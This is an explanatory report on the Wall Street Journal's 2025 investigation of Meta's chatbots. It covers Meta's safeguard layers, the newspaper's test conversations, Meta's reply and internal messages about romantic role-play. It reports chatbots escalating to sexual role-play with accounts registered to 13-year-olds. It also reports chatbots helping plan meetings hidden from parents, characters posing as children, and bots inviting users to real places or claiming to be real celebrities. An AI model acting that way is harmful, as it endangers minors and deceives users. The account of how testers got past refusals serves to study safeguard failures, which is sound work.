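# The Wall Street Journal's investigation of sexual role-play between Meta's chatbots and accounts of minors

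## Meta's chatbots and the safeguards meant to limit them

*Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children*, an investigation by Jeff Horwitz published in The Wall Street Journal on 26 April 2025, examines the chatbots that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, offers in its apps. Over several months, the newspaper held hundreds of test conversations and found that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users whose accounts or own words identified them as minors. Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use the products, but changed the products after the newspaper shared its findings. The tests covered more than one kind of chatbot, and Meta had several safeguards that worked in quite different ways.

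### The products

Meta AI is Meta's general assistant. People open it from the search bar or a blue circle in Meta's apps, and use it to look things up, make pictures or chat. Meta released it in the United States in September 2023, as a beta version on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) presented it alongside 28 other chatbots that had names, profiles and personalities. Celebrities played some of them, including Snoop Dogg as a "Dungeon Master" and Kendall Jenner as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion". These 28 were Meta's first AI characters, which are chatbots with a persona that run on the same technology as Meta AI. They attracted little use and Meta dropped them, according to *Meta AI*, an article on the German technology news site heise online.

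Users created the characters that matter more for the investigation. On 29 July 2024 Meta began opening AI Studio, its tool for building and sharing AI characters without programming, to the general public in the United States. In its launch post, Meta (2024) suggested making a cooking teacher or a writer of photo captions. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the creator first writes a short description of the character, from which the software generates a name, a tagline and a portrait. The creator then adds instructions on how the character behaves and sample replies for it to imitate, and can list topics that it must refuse to discuss. By default, every character also has a long-term memory, so it can bring up something a user mentioned in an earlier conversation.

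Creators chose whether a character was for themselves, close friends or everyone. Characters meant for close friends or everyone went to a review queue, and Meta notified the creator when they went live. Meta had therefore approved the popular user-made characters that the Journal tested. Users made characters for two years, until 10 August 2026, when Meta stopped letting them create or edit characters but left existing characters and chats active.

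The celebrity voices were separate from the celebrity characters of 2023, as a user who chose John Cena's voice was still talking to Meta AI. At its Connect conference in September 2024, Meta (2024) announced that people could now talk with Meta AI aloud, and that the voices of five actors would soon be among the options: Awkwafina, Judi Dench, Cena, Keegan-Michael Key and Kristen Bell. The voice features were available in English only, in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. CNN (2024) reported that the actors had partnered with Meta to train the chatbot to sound like them. In early August, Fortune (2024) had reported that Meta was in talks with Dench, Awkwafina and Key, and was offering film stars millions for the use of their recorded voices. The Journal later put the deals at up to seven figures and reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had assured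 the actors it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

Meta counted more than 400 million monthly users of Meta AI and 185 million weekly users at the time of the voice launch. Those figures cover every use of the assistant, so they give little indication of how many people talked to it as they would to a friend.

### Companionship and romantic role-play

A companion chatbot is one that people use for friendship, romance or other social interaction more than for tasks. The label describes how people use a chatbot as much as the product itself. The Journal reported that companionship remained the dominant use of Meta's AI characters, even though staff on Meta's AI products tried to steer people towards planning holidays, talking about sports and getting help with history homework. Meta banned explicit content but made an exception for romantic role-play, in which the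 chatbot plays a romantic partner, according to people familiar with the decision.

Psychologists call a one-sided bond with someone who does not know you a parasocial relationship, such as a teenager's imagined romance with a pop star. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because they answer users and may recall earlier conversations. The Journal reported that AI experts inside and outside Meta had warned that such bonds can become toxic when they grow too intense.

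### The layers that decide what a chatbot says

Meta publicly described most of its safeguards well before the tests. The longest description is in its September 2023 guide, *Building Generative AI Responsibly*. The safeguards take effect in a rough order.

The first safeguard is Meta's written content standards, which set out what its chatbots may and may not produce. These rules take effect only when people apply them in training the model and building filters. Meta (2024) said that when it built the April 2024 version of Meta AI, people sent prompts to the model and sorted the replies according to the company's guidelines. But in 2025, news outlets reported that Meta's internal rules themselves allowed inappropriate conversations with minors (Internet Safety 101, 2025).

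The second layer is training. A large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, first learns the patterns of language from a very large amount of text. Developers then adjust it in a stage called fine-tuning. Meta had people label the model's replies as safe or unsafe under its policies, and used the labels to train a second program, called a reward model, to score new replies. Meta then trained the chatbot to produce replies that score well. A complete answer to a harmful request is both helpful and unsafe, which made it hard for a single reward model to balance the two qualities, so Meta built one for safety and another for helpfulness. This training changes how likely each reply is but does not rule any out.

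Meta also wanted its AI characters to increase user engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on the models behind the characters, states this as the goal. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and the team used those predictions to select training examples. Meta tested each new version on live users for a week. Seven of the eight versions that followed the July 2024 launch increased engagement. The best of them raised how regularly people used the characters by 8.8 percent and how much they used them by 19.4 percent.

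The same team worked to reduce false refusals, in which a chatbot turns down a harmless request. The rate on real user traffic fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent. Reducing false refusals is sensible, since users dislike being lectured, but what counts as one depends on the rules. If the rules permit romantic role-play, declining it presumably counts as a false refusal, and training will push the model to decline it less often.

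Third, instructions set a chatbot's persona. Before the model replies, Meta's software assembles a single text containing, in order, a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), the character's own instructions and the conversation so far. The persona is therefore part of the text that the model continues. Nie and colleagues had a second model judge how often replies broke a character's instructions, and the rate fell from 26.6 percent in an early version to 5.8 percent six versions later. Characters thus became much better at staying in role, which is useful for a basketball expert but less welcome when the role itself is the problem.

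The fourth layer consists of filters, separate programs called classifiers that check the user's message before the model answers it and the answer before the user receives it. When a filter detects a violation, the user gets a reply that Meta wrote in advance. Meta documented such filters for Meta AI in 2023 and 2024. Nie and colleagues describe them for AI characters, where they also screen each new character when it is created and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. Filters enforce the standards along with any exceptions, so even a filter that works perfectly will let romantic role-play through if the standards exempt it.

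The last layer is the account, where ordinary software outside the model decides who can open a feature. The rule can be as simple as a minimum age. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes a newer Meta product that is only for people aged 18 and over. The minimum age was lower for the 2023 chatbots. In an October letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about chatbots and young users, Meta (2023) wrote that it permitted its generative AI features only from the age of 13, and that it kept retraining its models to be age-appropriate "for everyone 13 and older". This set the same standard for teenagers and adults. Late in 2024, according to employees and documents cited by the Journal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved barring registered teen accounts from user-made characters. Meta AI itself stayed open to everyone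 aged 13 and over.

Developers can also connect the account to the other layers by writing the user's age into the system prompt, applying stricter filters to teenagers, or giving teenagers a separate version of the chatbot. Neither the letter to Markey nor Meta's April 2024 description of Meta AI mentions any of these steps. Meta created a separate, more restricted version of Meta AI for teenagers' accounts only after the Journal had presented its results.

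Companies test these safeguards by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules. Meta's red teams spent thousands of hours testing the 2023 chatbots, including for sexually explicit content. Journalists and outside researchers run similar tests using accounts on which they pose as another kind of user, here usually a minor. The usual result is a failure rate, the share of attempts in which the system broke the rule being tested. This rate depends heavily on how hard the testers push and what they count as a failure, so a failure rate of 50 percent does not mean that the system breaks the rule in half of ordinary conversations.

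### Registered age and stated age

Registered age is the age recorded for the account, which the company's systems can act on before a conversation begins. Stated age is the age a user gives during the conversation, and it has an effect only if the model or a filter detects it in the text.

Two 13-year-olds could both tell Meta AI that they are 13, even though only one has an account that lists her age as 13. The other's account lists her as 19 because she entered a false birth date when signing up.

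| Safeguard | Account says 13 | Account says 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Account limit | Can close the feature before the first message | Lets her in as an adult |
| Age written into the system prompt | Gives the model her true age | Gives the model a false age |
| Filters | Can apply stricter rules to the account, and can react to the stated age | Can react only to the stated age |
| Training | Can make the model respond to the stated age | Can make the model respond to the stated age |

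In the first case, the company already has the information it needs, and a simple rule is enough. The second is harder because the model has to give one sentence in the chat more weight than the account record, and keep doing so many messages later. If the girl never mentions her age, the company has to rely on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to software estimates or document checks. Internet Safety 101 noted in September 2025 that Meta barred children under 13 but did not require age verification. The following month, two Meta executives, Mosseri and Wang (2025), wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that the company uses AI to place suspected teenagers under its teen protections even if they claim to be adults.

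A test proves more when the account is registered to a minor. If a chatbot fails with an account that lists the user's age as 19, Meta can fairly answer that the user misled it. It can't say that about an account registered to a 13-year-old, and the Journal's testers used such accounts too.

### What Meta told parents

Meta's main document for families was the Parents Guide to Generative AI. The guide, as the Journal quoted it in April 2025, described Meta's tools as "available to everyone" and as having "guidelines that tell a generative AI model what it can and cannot produce". It did not mention companionship or romantic role-play. The Journal's summary, that Meta had told parents the chatbots were safe and appropriate for all ages, is somewhat stronger than the words it quoted, though a parent could easily have taken them that way.

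Other statements from Meta came closer to such a promise. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023) said that training on its guidelines made the models less likely to give responses "potentially harmful or inappropriate for all ages", but warned that they could still produce inappropriate outputs. Meta also promised that parents who used its supervision tools would be notified the first time their teenager talked to one of its AIs, and could see which AIs the teenager chatted with. Neither feature would tell parents what the conversations were about. Markey had asked whether Meta had researched the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. In its reply, Meta listed safeguards and the experts it consulted, but cited no study.

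A revised version of *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which the online-safety organisation ConnectSafely wrote for Meta, appeared on 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's article. It keeps the phrase "available to everyone" and replaces "guidelines" with "content standards". The topics it advises parents to discuss with their teenagers are recognising AI-generated images, checking facts, honesty in schoolwork, privacy and scams, but not romantic or sexual conversation with a chatbot.

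## The Journal's tests and what they found

Staff in several Meta departments had warned that the company, in its rush to make its chatbots popular, had quietly given them the ability to act out sexual fantasies and was not protecting underage users from it. The Wall Street Journal learned of these warnings from people familiar with them and set out to see how the chatbots behaved. One Meta employee had written in an internal note that red teaming found several cases in which the AI broke its rules "within a few prompts", even after the tester claimed to be 13. Checking for a fault that insiders have already noticed is a good way to confirm that it exists, but gives little idea of how often ordinary users run into it.

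### How the newspaper tested the chatbots

The tests began in January 2025, according to *Incident 1040* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. They continued into the last days before the article appeared on 26 April. Reporters held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with characters made by users, and presented themselves as people of different ages. Meta changed its products during this period, so conversations in January and April may have involved quite different safeguards.

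Some test accounts were registered with Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds, the youngest users Meta allows. Testers also began some conversations by stating an age and school grade. For other conversations, the Journal reported only what the user said about their age, not the age registered on the account.

In another set of conversations, the tester was openly an adult and the chatbot played a minor. These conversations tested whether Meta's software would take that role in a romantic or sexual story. Staff had warned about this as well as about the danger to young users, so the newspaper was following up on both concerns.

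The published evidence consists of summaries and short quotations. The newspaper chose not to print the more explicit passages.

### Meta AI and the accounts of minors

When the tests began, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Testers who opened by stating their age and grade got the same result. The role-play with registered minors is the Journal's most serious finding, because Meta had the user's age on file before the first message.

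The chatbot typically started with an innocent romantic scene, such as a walk on a beach at sunset, and moved quickly to kissing and declarations of desire. If the user reciprocated and wanted to continue, it described sexual acts. When testers asked what else was possible, it listed more scenarios.

Meta later accused the newspaper of manipulating the chatbots, so it matters who took each step. In the typical conversation, the chatbot itself moved the story from romance to desire, and the explicit part followed only after the user encouraged it. A teenager who felt uneasy and stopped replying would not have got that far, but a curious or flattered one could easily have given the same encouragement as the testers.

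The Journal reported that Meta AI also routinely worked the user's age into the role-play, for example by planning how to hide a meeting from the teenager's parents.

The model clearly registered the user's stated age, but used it like any other fact about a partner in a story, such as a job or a home town. Anything in a conversation can shape a model's reply, whether or not the model has been trained to treat a user's age as a reason to stop. A model can also fail to act on a stated age because it overlooks the statement or loses track of it in a long conversation, but better memory for what users say would not have solved the problem here and could even have made the replies worse.

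Meta AI often refused sexual prompts at first, or tried to divert young users to something harmless such as building a snowman, but these refusals often did not last. They suggest that Meta had built some protection against these conversations, but that it was too weak.

Before the article appeared, Meta gave accounts registered to teenagers a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing. Reporters then tested again and found that Meta AI still often permitted sexual role-play when a user said they were underage. In one conversation, it told the test account "We need to be careful" while playing a track coach in a romantic relationship with a middle-school student.

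The difference between the two results makes sense because registered age is much easier to act on than stated age. Meta acted on registered age soon after the Journal approached the company, but by late April it was not reliably doing the same for stated age.

### The licensed voices

The Journal found that chatbots using the celebrity voices were "equally willing" to hold sexual conversations. A user who picked one of these voices was still talking to Meta AI, so there was little reason to expect better behaviour unless Meta had added a special check.

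In John Cena's voice, Meta AI told a user identifying as a 14-year-old girl that it wanted her but first needed to know she was ready. After she said she was, it went on to a graphic sexual scenario. Her answer should have made no difference, because a 14-year-old cannot legally consent to sex with an adult anywhere in the United States.

Some coverage overstated what the Cena conversation shows. The Journal wrote only that the user identified as 14, but Engadget's *Meta's AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations* described the user as "an account labeled as a 14-year-old", which would mean that Meta had the age on file. The conversation is therefore evidence about stated age, while the evidence about registered age comes from the accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

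In another conversation in Cena's voice, the tester asked what would happen if a police officer walked in after a sexual encounter with a 17-year-old fan. Still playing Cena, the chatbot narrated his arrest for statutory rape, the end of his wrestling career, and the loss of his titles and sponsors.

The Journal concluded from such replies that the chatbots "demonstrated awareness" that the behaviour was wrong and illegal, which is probably an overstatement. The tester had introduced the police officer, and an arrest is the obvious next scene. A model trained on a vast amount of text can write that scene without being aware of anything.

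The arrest scene shows that Meta AI could already tell a criminal relationship from a lawful one. It connected the act and the age with statutory rape, yet carried on with the story. The coach who urged caution and the plans to deceive parents also make sense only if the relationship is forbidden. Meta's training had failed to make the model stop when it identified such a relationship. Any filter that checked the replies also had a very clear warning sign to detect, an accusation of statutory rape in the middle of a sexual role-play.

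When testers asked, some of the chatbots talked about romantic encounters in the roles of characters that their voice actors had played, including Princess Anna, Kristen Bell's character in Disney's film *Frozen*. *Meta's celebrity AI chatbots accused of sexting minors*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, quotes Meta AI speaking in Bell's voice. It called the user a young lad, "only 12 years old", and described their love as pure and innocent. The reply is romantic and not explicit, but in it the chatbot itself gives the user's age, which is below Meta's minimum.

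There is less evidence about Judi Dench's voice. The Journal named her among the actors whose voices Meta had licensed, and its general finding about the celebrity voices presumably covers hers, but it did not quote a conversation in her voice, Awkwafina's or Keegan-Michael Key's.

Meta had assured the actors that it would keep their voices out of explicit conversations. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things*, wrote that the actors' contracts restricted such use, but the Journal article that Nusca was summarising mentions an assurance and does not quote any contract. The distinction would probably matter if one of the actors sued Meta. Either way, Meta had promised something its system could not deliver, because one model generated the words for every voice and that model's safeguards failed.

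None of the actors is known to have complained when the article came out. Representatives of Cena and Dench did not respond to the newspaper, and a spokesman for Bell declined to comment. Disney objected through a spokesman, who said that the company "did not, and would never, authorize Meta" to put its characters in inappropriate scenarios, and that it had demanded an immediate end to the "harmful misuse of our intellectual property".

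Disney's complaint was separate from any the actors might have made, because Disney owns Princess Anna and Bell could sell Meta only the use of her voice. Disney said only that the content "may have been accessible" to users, particularly minors. Meta sharply limited explicit conversations in the licensed voices after it saw the Journal's findings.

### Characters made by users

The Journal reviewed the user-made characters that Meta recommended as "popular" and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. One of these characters opened the conversation with a joke about being "friends with benefits". Sexual scenarios with adults did not in themselves break Meta's rules, because the company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

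The more troubling characters claimed to be children. One that presented itself as a 12-year-old boy promised a user who said he was an adult man that it would not tell its parents the two were dating.

Other characters were more openly sexual. Two that the Journal named, "Hottie Boy" and "Submissive Schoolgirl", tried to steer conversations towards sexting. In February the newspaper gave Meta transcripts in which the schoolgirl character tried to lead the user into fantasies where it played a child under the control of an authority figure. The character was still available in April.

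This delay is harder to excuse than a bad reply from Meta AI. Stopping a whole class of replies takes time because the model generates each one anew and may never repeat it, but a moderator can look up a character's profile and delete the character. The name alone should have attracted attention in Meta's review queue, and by February Meta also had the transcripts.

Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users* adds that the schoolgirl character said it was in eighth grade, which would make it 13 or 14. This detail is plausible but calls for some care, because Gizmodo also identified "Hottie Boy" as the 12-year-old, whereas the Journal described the two separately and gave no age for "Hottie Boy".

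After Meta saw the findings, some characters that used to claim to be underage began to call themselves "ageless", though they sometimes failed to keep this up later in the conversation. Even a consistent label would have made little difference, because a character that talks about its school and its parents still comes across as a child. Adults could still engage in romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school age. The Journal noted that this appeared to differ from the practice of some major competitors, including the free services of OpenAI and Google's Gemini.

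A reporter in Oakland, California, started a conversation with a character that described itself as an Indian-American high school junior. The character said she was also from Oakland and suggested meeting at a real café within six blocks of the reporter's location. The Journal said characters of this kind began less suggestively, then used biographical details from the test account to move towards romance.

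The reporter then said that he was a 43-year-old man and asked the character to direct the story. It described sneaking him into its bedroom for a romantic encounter. In a scene set the next morning, it defended the relationship to its parents. Of the conversations the newspaper described in detail, this one is perhaps the best evidence of what a character did without the tester steering the plot.

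The danger is that a lonely or confused user might go to the café, where no one would be waiting. Within months, Reuters reported a death that began with a similar invitation.

### Meta's reply

Meta first responded publicly in the article itself. The company called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions. A spokesman said that the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but that Meta had nevertheless taken further measures against people who want to "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". Nusca pointed out that Meta did not deny that the products had behaved this way.

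Meta's reply addresses both how much effort the testers needed and how rare such conversations are. Its mention of hours is hard to reconcile with the employee's note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts. The Journal also described the escalation as rapid, and some of the characters steered towards sex themselves. Meta's point about effort is fair for the conversations in which Meta AI first refused and the tester persisted, and the Journal itself compared its methods to red teaming.

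The need for persistence is a weak defence where children are concerned. Teenagers have a lot of time and are curious about sex, and many enjoy finding out what a chatbot can be made to say. A safeguard that fails on a 13-year-old's second try offers very little protection.

Meta may well be right that most people never have such a conversation. Gizmodo accepted this but doubted that nobody was trying, given the booming market for sexual chatbots. Only Meta could have counted these conversations, and it gave no figures in its reply. The Journal reported that companionship, the main use of Meta's AI characters, often had romantic overtones. That finding makes romantic conversation difficult to dismiss as fringe, but it does not show how many minors had sexual conversations.

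The chatbots were live products and did produce the replies, so "hypothetical" was a poor choice of word. The children were imaginary, but real 13-year-olds could open the same assistant in the same apps.

### Why the tests give no failure rate

The Journal did not publish the number of attempts and failures or any full transcripts. It described frequency with words such as "often", "regularly" and "routinely". If, for example, it held 300 conversations about sexual topics, those words could fit either 100 failures or 250.

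Even with a count, a reader would need to know what the newspaper treated as a failure. If a chatbot refused twice and then went along with a kiss, one tester might record a success for the safeguards, while a stricter one would record a failure, just as for a conversation that ended in an explicit scene. The failure rate would also depend on whether the testers counted conversations or single messages.

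It would have been especially useful for reporters to send the same messages from an account registered to a 13-year-old and one registered to an adult, which could have shown whether the registered age had any effect in January. Similar results would suggest that Meta's systems ignored the registered age, while fewer failures on the child's account would suggest that they used it, but not well enough. From what the newspaper published, either explanation is possible.

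The support for each finding also varies a good deal.

| Finding | Published support |
|---|---|
| Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds | A summary of the tests, without a count |
| Meta AI did so in Cena's voice | Short quotations from two conversations |
| Meta AI held a romantic conversation with a 12-year-old in Bell's voice | One quotation, in Information Age |
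| Meta AI did so in Dench's voice | Only the general finding about celebrity voices |
| The vast majority of "popular" characters took part in sexual scenarios with adults | A summary and two examples, without the number of characters reviewed |
| A character used an adult's location and played a high-school student in a romance | A detailed account of one conversation |

The finding about accounts of 13-year-olds is the most important in the table. It rests on the newspaper's word, but there are good reasons to accept it. Meta received the findings before publication and had a strong incentive to dispute them, but instead criticized the testers' methods. It then restricted Meta AI for these accounts. The Journal also reported that its results agreed with many of the conclusions of Meta's own safety staff. That agreement is useful evidence but not fully independent, since concerns inside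 Meta had prompted the tests.

Engadget, Gizmodo, Information Age and Nusca retold the Journal's findings and reported no tests of their own, so their articles do not count as further confirmation.

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a chatbot can engage in sexual role-play with a minor's account, and the Journal had such cases for both Meta AI and user-made characters. The published material does not show whether Meta AI failed in most of the tests or in most conversations with teenagers.

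### Other reporting on Meta's AI characters

Other journalists also tried the user-made characters, some of them months before the Journal started its tests. In the week that AI Studio launched in the summer of 2024, a Business Insider reporter spent a day chatting with these characters and came away with "six new boyfriends and four new girlfriends". Two of them had asked the reporter out. So romantic characters were easy to find from the beginning.

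In February 2025 the business magazine Fast Company reported that characters on Instagram could resemble children and hold romantic conversations with users. Zafar's *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids* describes one of the magazine's examples, a character called "Ageless Love" that told the user it was 15 and feeling "vulnerable". Jackson's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* (2025) summarises the magazine's finding more strongly, saying that characters that appeared as children could become hyper-sexual. Meta declined to comment on why users' characters could end up resembling children.

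This report supports the Journal's findings better than the later retellings do, because it appeared two months earlier. It also means Meta heard about childlike characters from two publications in the same month. The word "ageless" guarantees little, since this character had it in its name and still gave its age as 15.

Horwitz later reported on Meta's chatbots for Reuters. In late August 2025, the agency published another investigation of them, *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. It found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and other stars. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool. Unlike Cena and Bell, who had sold Meta their voices and received an assurance in return, these celebrities had not given Meta permission.

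Over several weeks of testing, the celebrity chatbots often insisted they were the real people. They routinely made sexual advances and often invited the test user to meet. Those based on adults produced realistic intimate pictures of the stars when asked. Meta had also let users publish chatbots of child celebrities. When a tester asked one based on a 16-year-old film actor for a picture at the beach, it generated a lifelike shirtless image of him.

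Reuters had reported earlier that month that a Meta chatbot invited a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York City, and that he suffered a fatal fall on the way. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner. The case has no connection with the Journal's tests, but it shows that a user can take a chatbot's invitation literally.

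In April Meta had blamed the testers, but in August its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the tools should not have created intimate images of adult celebrities or any pictures of child celebrities. He blamed the pictures of women in lingerie on failures to enforce Meta's policies. Those policies forbid "direct impersonation", but Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found some without the label. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared, and Stone declined to comment on the removals.

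Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubted the parody defence would succeed. California law prohibits using a person's name or likeness for commercial advantage unless the work is entirely new, and he thought chatbots that simply use the stars' images would not qualify for that exception. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, was more concerned about safety, because stalkers already threaten well-known artists and a chatbot that claims to be the real person could encourage them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its incident monitor as one of actual harm. Its entry, *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), cites the use of people's likenesses without their consent.

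Ordinary users made some of these characters, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had created at least three of the celebrity chatbots, including two of Swift, as well as several openly sexual characters. One of the sexual characters offered to cast the user as an 18-year-old sold into sexual slavery. Stone said the employee had made the chatbots for product testing. According to data displayed on the employee's chatbots, users had interacted with them more than 10 million times. An interaction may be a single message, so the figure does not show how many people were involved or how many were minors. Still, it suggests that flirting with Meta's chatbots was not a fringe use. Meta removed the employee's chatbots shortly after Reuters began testing them.

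## Who decided to allow romantic role-play

Meta decided to let its chatbots play romantic partners. Most of the evidence about that decision comes from the Journal's article and a court filing that became public nine months later. The Journal relied mainly on unnamed people who had worked on the chatbots or knew of the discussions. The filing includes emails and messages that Meta employees wrote in 2024. Neither source quotes anything Mark Zuckerberg wrote, so they show his part in the decisions only through what other people said about him.

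### The Defcon contest and the exemption

Meta, which sells advertising and serves users of all ages, at first set strict limits on racy conversation. Start-ups, by contrast, were filling the app stores with companion chatbots that produced sexual pictures and dialogue on request.

The Wall Street Journal traced Meta's decision to allow romantic role-play to the aftermath of Defcon, a major hacker conference, in 2023. Participants in a contest there tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but it was also more boring. Product managers later told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. People familiar with the episode said this rebuke led Meta to relax its limits, including by exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content.

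This account of the exemption's origin rests on unnamed sources, and staff heard of Zuckerberg's complaint only through their product managers. The Journal does not report that he asked for the exemption or approved it. A complaint that a chatbot is dull could also lead to a livelier tone or fewer refusals of harmless questions. The article does not say who at Meta decided to allow explicit romance, or when. Elsewhere, the Journal reports more broadly that Zuckerberg pushed Meta towards several decisions that loosened limits to make the chatbots as engaging as possible.

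The exemption almost certainly existed. Meta was still offering romantic role-play to adults in April 2025, and that August Reuters revealed internal rules that permitted romantic conversations with children. But the exemption's link to Defcon and to Zuckerberg's complaint depends on the Journal's sources.

Meta allowed romantic role-play even though, according to the same people, staff had warned that it would let adults talk to hypersexualised underage characters and give young users access to chatbots that would act out sex with children.

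The Journal's 2025 tests found both problems. If the sources remembered the warnings correctly, neither should have surprised Meta. But people who opposed a decision that went badly may later remember their objections as clearer than they were, so messages from the time are especially useful.

### What employees wrote in early 2024

The messages come from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, brought against Meta in December 2023 over dangers to children on its platforms. Chatbots became part of the case late, and in October 2025 Meta objected that it was "entirely infeasible" to provide chatbot records four months before the trial. The state won access to them at a hearing on 7 November, as Axios reported in *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The filing with the messages became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the trial began. Meta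 lost the trial. Horwitz, who wrote the Journal's article, described the messages in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to making and marketing a product that would create romantic characters under 18 for adults, which Sinha did not believe was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to stop adults from creating these characters, because "it sexualizes minors".

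This exchange is the strongest evidence that Meta's own experts foresaw the problem, because it is dated and names Sinha and Davis, who both held senior jobs in child safety or safety generally. Reuters dates the release of the companion chatbots to early 2024, and Meta opened AI Studio to the general public only that July. Sinha and Davis therefore raised the problem well before most people could make a character. However, the quoted words concern only adults and childlike characters, so they confirm only half of the warning the Journal reported. Sinha and Davis did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

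In February, an employee whose name is redacted in the public version of the filing wrote in a message that Zuckerberg believed Meta should block AI companions from having "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. According to the employee, he also believed that adults should not be able to interact with "U18 AIs for romance purposes", meaning romantic characters under 18. He apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis on the second point.

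According to a meeting summary dated 20 February, however, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to "allow adults to engage in racier conversation on topics like sex". Reuters gives no exact day for the other February message, so it is unclear which came first or whether both describe the same discussion.

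In March 2024, an employee wrote to a colleague that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of Meta's generative AI group had pushed back, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. In October 2025, Meta said that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions*. This control seems to have been narrower than the one staff had wanted, which would have turned off generative AI altogether.

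The March exchange also mentions work on "Romance AI chatbots" that people under 18 would be allowed to use. Weak training or a missing filter could explain why a chatbot became explicit with a 13-year-old, but teenagers' access to romantic chatbots was planned. The quoted words do not show how explicit these chatbots were meant to be, and a flirtatious character that stops at a kiss is very different from what the Journal found.

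Nick Clegg, who was Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also objected. In an email for which Reuters gives no date, he worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted an inevitable backlash. One of the company's most senior executives therefore shared the child-safety staff's doubts. The email does not show whether Zuckerberg read it or replied. Clegg did not respond to Reuters either.

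### What the messages show about Zuckerberg

New Mexico argued in its filing that these papers showed Zuckerberg had driven Meta to overrule its safety staff and go without reasonable safeguards against sexually exploitative conversations between chatbots and children. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of cherry-picking documents. He said even those clearly showed Zuckerberg directing that "explicit AIs shouldn't be available to younger users" and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters under 18.

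Stone's objection to the selection is reasonable, because lawyers choose documents that help their case and the rest of the correspondence could support a different conclusion. But he also relied on the same documents to defend Meta, so both interpretations depend on their exact wording.

Much of the disagreement is because the two sides have different safeguards in mind. The table shows Zuckerberg's reported view of each safeguard, including two that the Journal described.

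| Safeguard | Zuckerberg's reported position | Evidence for his position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit conversations with minors | In favour, at least for younger teenagers | Message from February 2024 | Meta AI held such conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds in January 2025 |
| No romance between adults and characters under 18 | In favour | Message from February 2024 | Such romances were still possible in April 2025 |
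| A way for parents to turn generative AI off | Against | Exchange from March 2024 | Meta announced a narrower control in October 2025 |
| Companion chatbots for older teenagers only | Against at first | Unnamed sources | Meta chose a different limit in late 2024 |
| No user-made characters for registered teenagers | In favour after lobbying | Employees and documents cited by the Journal | Meta adopted the limit in late 2024 |

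The state's argument is strongest on parental controls, which staff asked for and Zuckerberg reportedly decided against. Its argument about romantic characters under 18 does not match the February message, in which he agrees with the safety staff.

The summary of 20 February is also weaker evidence for the state than it first appears. "Less restrictive than proposed" would be damning if the proposal was about children, but Reuters does not describe the proposal, and the quoted words mention only adults. Someone can want adults to talk more freely about sex and still want firm limits for teenagers.

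Meta's reading of the message has problems too. Stone spoke of "younger users", which many people would take to mean everyone under 18. In Reuters's paraphrase of the message, the limit was certain only for younger teenagers, so it is unclear what a 17-year-old could do. The limit also covered only explicit conversations and did not rule out romance for teenagers. A month later, employees were discussing romance chatbots for them. Stone also described Zuckerberg's view as a direction, but the employee had reported it as a belief.

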